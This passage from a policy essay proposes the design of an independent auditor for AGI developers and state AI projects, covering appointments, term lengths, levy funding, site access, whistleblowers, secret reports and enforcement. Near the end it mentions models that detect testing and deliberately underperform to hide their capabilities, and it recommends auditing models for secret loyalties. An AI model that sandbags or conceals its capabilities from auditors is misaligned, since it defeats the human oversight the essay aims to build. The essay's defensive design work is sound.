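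Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. That expertise would be valuable even without a new auditor, because legislators who depend on a state AI project's experts can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. They also recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. The project's auditor should therefore check who can change a model's instructions and whether anyone could do so alone.

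### One design, worked through

The design below is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. It assumes a country in which two parties or blocs take turns in government. The office would audit every AGI developer above a certain size, public or private.

- The outside body is a committee of 12 legislators, six from the governing side and six from the opposition.
- For each vacancy, the national academies of science and engineering propose three people, and the committee appoints one with at least eight votes. If it hasn't agreed after six months, the academies' first choice takes the post. Nobody who has worked for a developer or owned shares in one during the past two years is eligible.
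- The term is ten years, once only.
- Removal takes nine of the 12 votes, after three retired judges have found serious misconduct or incapacity. Any suspension or compulsory leave needs the same nine votes and ends after 90 days. An auditee can't start a removal case.
- Developers pay for the office through a levy, and the state guarantees a minimum budget.
- Auditors may enter any site, copy any record, run their own tests on any model and talk to any employee in private.
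- The office reports every six months. The committee gets the full report, and a public version follows within 60 days.
- The head of the project or company must answer each recommendation in writing within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the auditor marks it urgent. A refusal must include reasons.

Requiring eight votes for an appointment means that at least two members from the other side must agree. Without the six-month rule, a government under audit could keep a post empty, as Poland's did with seats on its audit office's council. But the rule also lets a side that likes the academies' first choice wait out the six months. The academies would also become a target for political pressure, so their own appointments would need watching.

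The levy follows a suggestion by Stein and colleagues to fund public and outside auditors from a mixture of the public budget and industry fees. Suppose the office has 400 staff, who cost $350,000 each with overheads, and spends $60 million a year on computing, for a total budget of $200 million. If developers share the levy according to the computing power they use for training, one that uses 40 percent of the total pays $80 million. Developers must pay by law, and the committee holds the money in a fund, so a developer can't cut the auditor's income after a harsh report.

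If the levy rose and fell with total computing power, the auditor would lose money whenever her findings persuaded developers to slow down. Setting the budget first and then dividing it among developers avoids this problem. If there is only one project, it pays the whole levy, so one late payment could close the office. The guaranteed minimum and a reserve of a year's costs would reduce that risk.

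Access would be hard to secure at a state project because auditors would need security clearances. In the US the executive grants those, so it could reject the best auditors without changing the office's budget or legal powers. The law could set a deadline for each decision and let a judge review refusals. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving her board the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors who work on site, which would at least give a judge a standard to apply.

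Employees also need a safe way to reach the auditor. Some American agencies have channels for staff who disagree with a technical decision. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case. Hastings-Woodhouse would let an AGI project's employees stay anonymous by having someone else represent them. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are much less protective.

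In the US, *Bowsher v. Synar* would probably bar a legislative audit office from enforcing the law, and the president might need a role in removing the auditor.

### One head or five members?

A single person could run the office, as the Comptroller General and the C&AG do, or it could have five members on staggered ten-year terms, with one seat falling vacant every two years. The comparison below assumes that everyone serves a full term and that successors take over at once.

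| | Single head | Five staggered members |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies during a four-year government | A 40% chance of one | Two of the five seats |
| Vacancies during a five-year government | A 50% chance of one | Two or three seats |
| Vacancies during an eight-year government | An 80% chance of one | Four seats |
| Effect of one bad appointment | Up to ten years of weak audits | One bad vote in five |

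Whether the office has one head or five members, a four-year government fills 40 percent of the leadership on average. But with a single head, luck determines whether a government chooses the whole leadership or none of it. With five members, every four-year government fills two seats, one short of a majority.

This advantage mostly disappears for a government that lasts eight years. It would fill its third seat between its fourth and sixth year, and its appointees would then hold a majority until it left office. Averaged over all possible timings, they would hold that majority for three years, compared with 3.2 years under a single head the government had chosen. Its successor would need another four to six years to appoint a majority. Staggered terms therefore protect against one bad election much better than against a long period of one-party rule.

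The first appointments are also risky. The first five members would need terms of two, four, six, eight and ten years to set up the rotation, so whoever chose them would have chosen the majority for the first six years. If AGI arrives soon, those could be the only years that matter. The eight-vote rule should therefore apply from the first day, and the members should draw lots for the short terms.

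Five members can also disagree, delay and avoid individual responsibility. One member could lead each audit and sign the report, which would keep the personal responsibility that John Tiner wanted at the NAO. Any two members could start an audit, and the others could publish a dissent but not stop the report. A government that had appointed three friendly members would still face audits led by the other two.

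Five members seem better than a single head for auditing a state project, because a government has so much to gain from capturing a single head. For private developers with rivals, the choice matters less, and a single head would be quicker.

### Ten years is a long time in AI

A long term mainly protects a person's independence, but an expert whom the committee appoints today may know little about the systems that exist in year eight. This is somewhat of a concern if the office has a single head. The office could still change its methods during the term, and most of the technical work would fall to staff, whom it could hire for two or three years at a time. A five-member office would also get a new member every second year.

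Audit reports go out of date quickly, so the office could publish a list of the findings still in force, using the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose. If a developer changed its model, its clean report would come off the list until the auditor had reviewed the new version.

The pace of AI development is a reason to give the auditor a long term. A developer can stall until a two-year term runs out, especially if it expects to finish its most dangerous work before the auditor understands the company.

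### Where would the auditors come from?

Most of the people who best understand frontier AI work, or used to work, for the companies that build it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a central project might recruit many or even most of them. Academic researchers may lack the knowledge to replace them. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, so a strong publication record doesn't prove that someone can judge whether a project is safe.

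She would look to evaluators such as METR, the government's own AI testing centre and people who have tested military technology. The last group is probably the most promising, since its members know how to question a confident engineering team and seldom own shares in an AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia so that no one organisation needs every skill.

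It also helps to apply the strictest rules only to the few people who sign reports. They could be required to sell their shares and to wait two years before joining the office and again after leaving it. An engineer who left a developer last month could still work on audits of other companies. Extending the full waiting period to all 400 staff would protect the office's independence but leave it short of competent people.

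An official auditor's staff would probably have friends at AI companies, as some of METR's staff do, and friendships are harder to regulate than shareholdings. Rotating audit teams between developers would help a little, but not if there is only one AGI project.

### What a secret audit can publish

Some of the secrecy is legitimate. A report explaining how testers got a model to design a weapon would be dangerous to publish, and a state project would also have military secrets. But an auditor who can't publish loses her main source of influence, and the public has to take her conclusions on trust.

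Inspectors general already write for both audiences. Findings by the Defense Department's inspector general go to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish them within 60 days, without material that would threaten national security. In the design above, the auditor would decide what to remove from the public version, and the developer could appeal to a judge. In each public report, the auditor would give the overall conclusion and say whether the removed evidence supports it.

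The regular timetable matters as much as the wording. If a report is due every June and December, everyone notices when one doesn't appear.

Legislators who read the full report may also find something alarming that the law forbids them to discuss. The committee should therefore be able to publish any passage by eight votes. Frightened or careless members could release something useful to an enemy, but eight votes would require at least two members from each side.

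Urgent warnings need a faster route. Since 1959 the US government has used the CRITIC system to send news of imminent threats to the president and other top officials. In the system's first year, the time such news took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting it to warn of dangerous AI capabilities. Each message reaches all its recipients at once, which is particularly useful for an auditor because no recipient can hold a warning back without the others knowing.

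### Evidence from the developer's own machines

An auditor of AI relies on logs, test results and models that the developer controls. Jim Germer argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification.

The auditor can partly address this by copying important logs as the developer's computers produce them. If a manager later deleted an embarrassing entry, the two copies would differ. The auditor could also compare the project's electricity use with its declared training runs, and choose her own tests without telling the developer beforehand. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, these methods raise the risk of getting caught, but they don't help with decisions that nobody wrote down.

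Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. If the developer's own model wrote the summary, the auditor would be relying on the system she was supposed to examine. Running her own model on site, under the developer's supervision, would be safer.

Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that models can detect when they are being tested, and warns that they might deliberately perform badly to hide what they can do. Nat Purser works for an institute that supports compulsory audits for frontier developers, but she also says oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

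Rules on appointments and funding can't ensure that an auditor can tell whether a model is safe, because the developer may be just as badly fooled as the auditor. But an auditor who can't tell should report that, and a secure job makes it much easier to do so when a company or a president wants good news.

### An auditor who can't stop a training run

Bogen, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The GAO's impoundment findings support her argument, since the White House budget office has mostly not changed its behavior in response. If a bad report has no consequences, a developer could even welcome an auditor because being audited makes it look respectable.

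The remedy is to have a regulator act on the auditor's report. A law could forbid a developer to start its largest training runs, or to let its staff use a new model, until an up-to-date audit report exists and the regulator has published a decision on it. A report with any conclusion would meet the audit requirement, so the auditor would have no veto. She would need a deadline, because otherwise she could block a project by delaying the report.

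Besides prompting the regulator to act, a bad audit of a private company could lead customers to switch to a rival and insurers to raise their prices. People the company had harmed could also use the findings in court. These consequences might often make a formal order to stop unnecessary.

A state project has no customers to lose, and its regulator works for the government that wants the project to continue. Committee members who read the auditor's reports could still refuse funding, call the project's leaders to testify or warn the public, and the project's own engineers might refuse to keep working. If the government doesn't need opposition votes and the engineers keep working, even a well-protected auditor can only put her warning on record.
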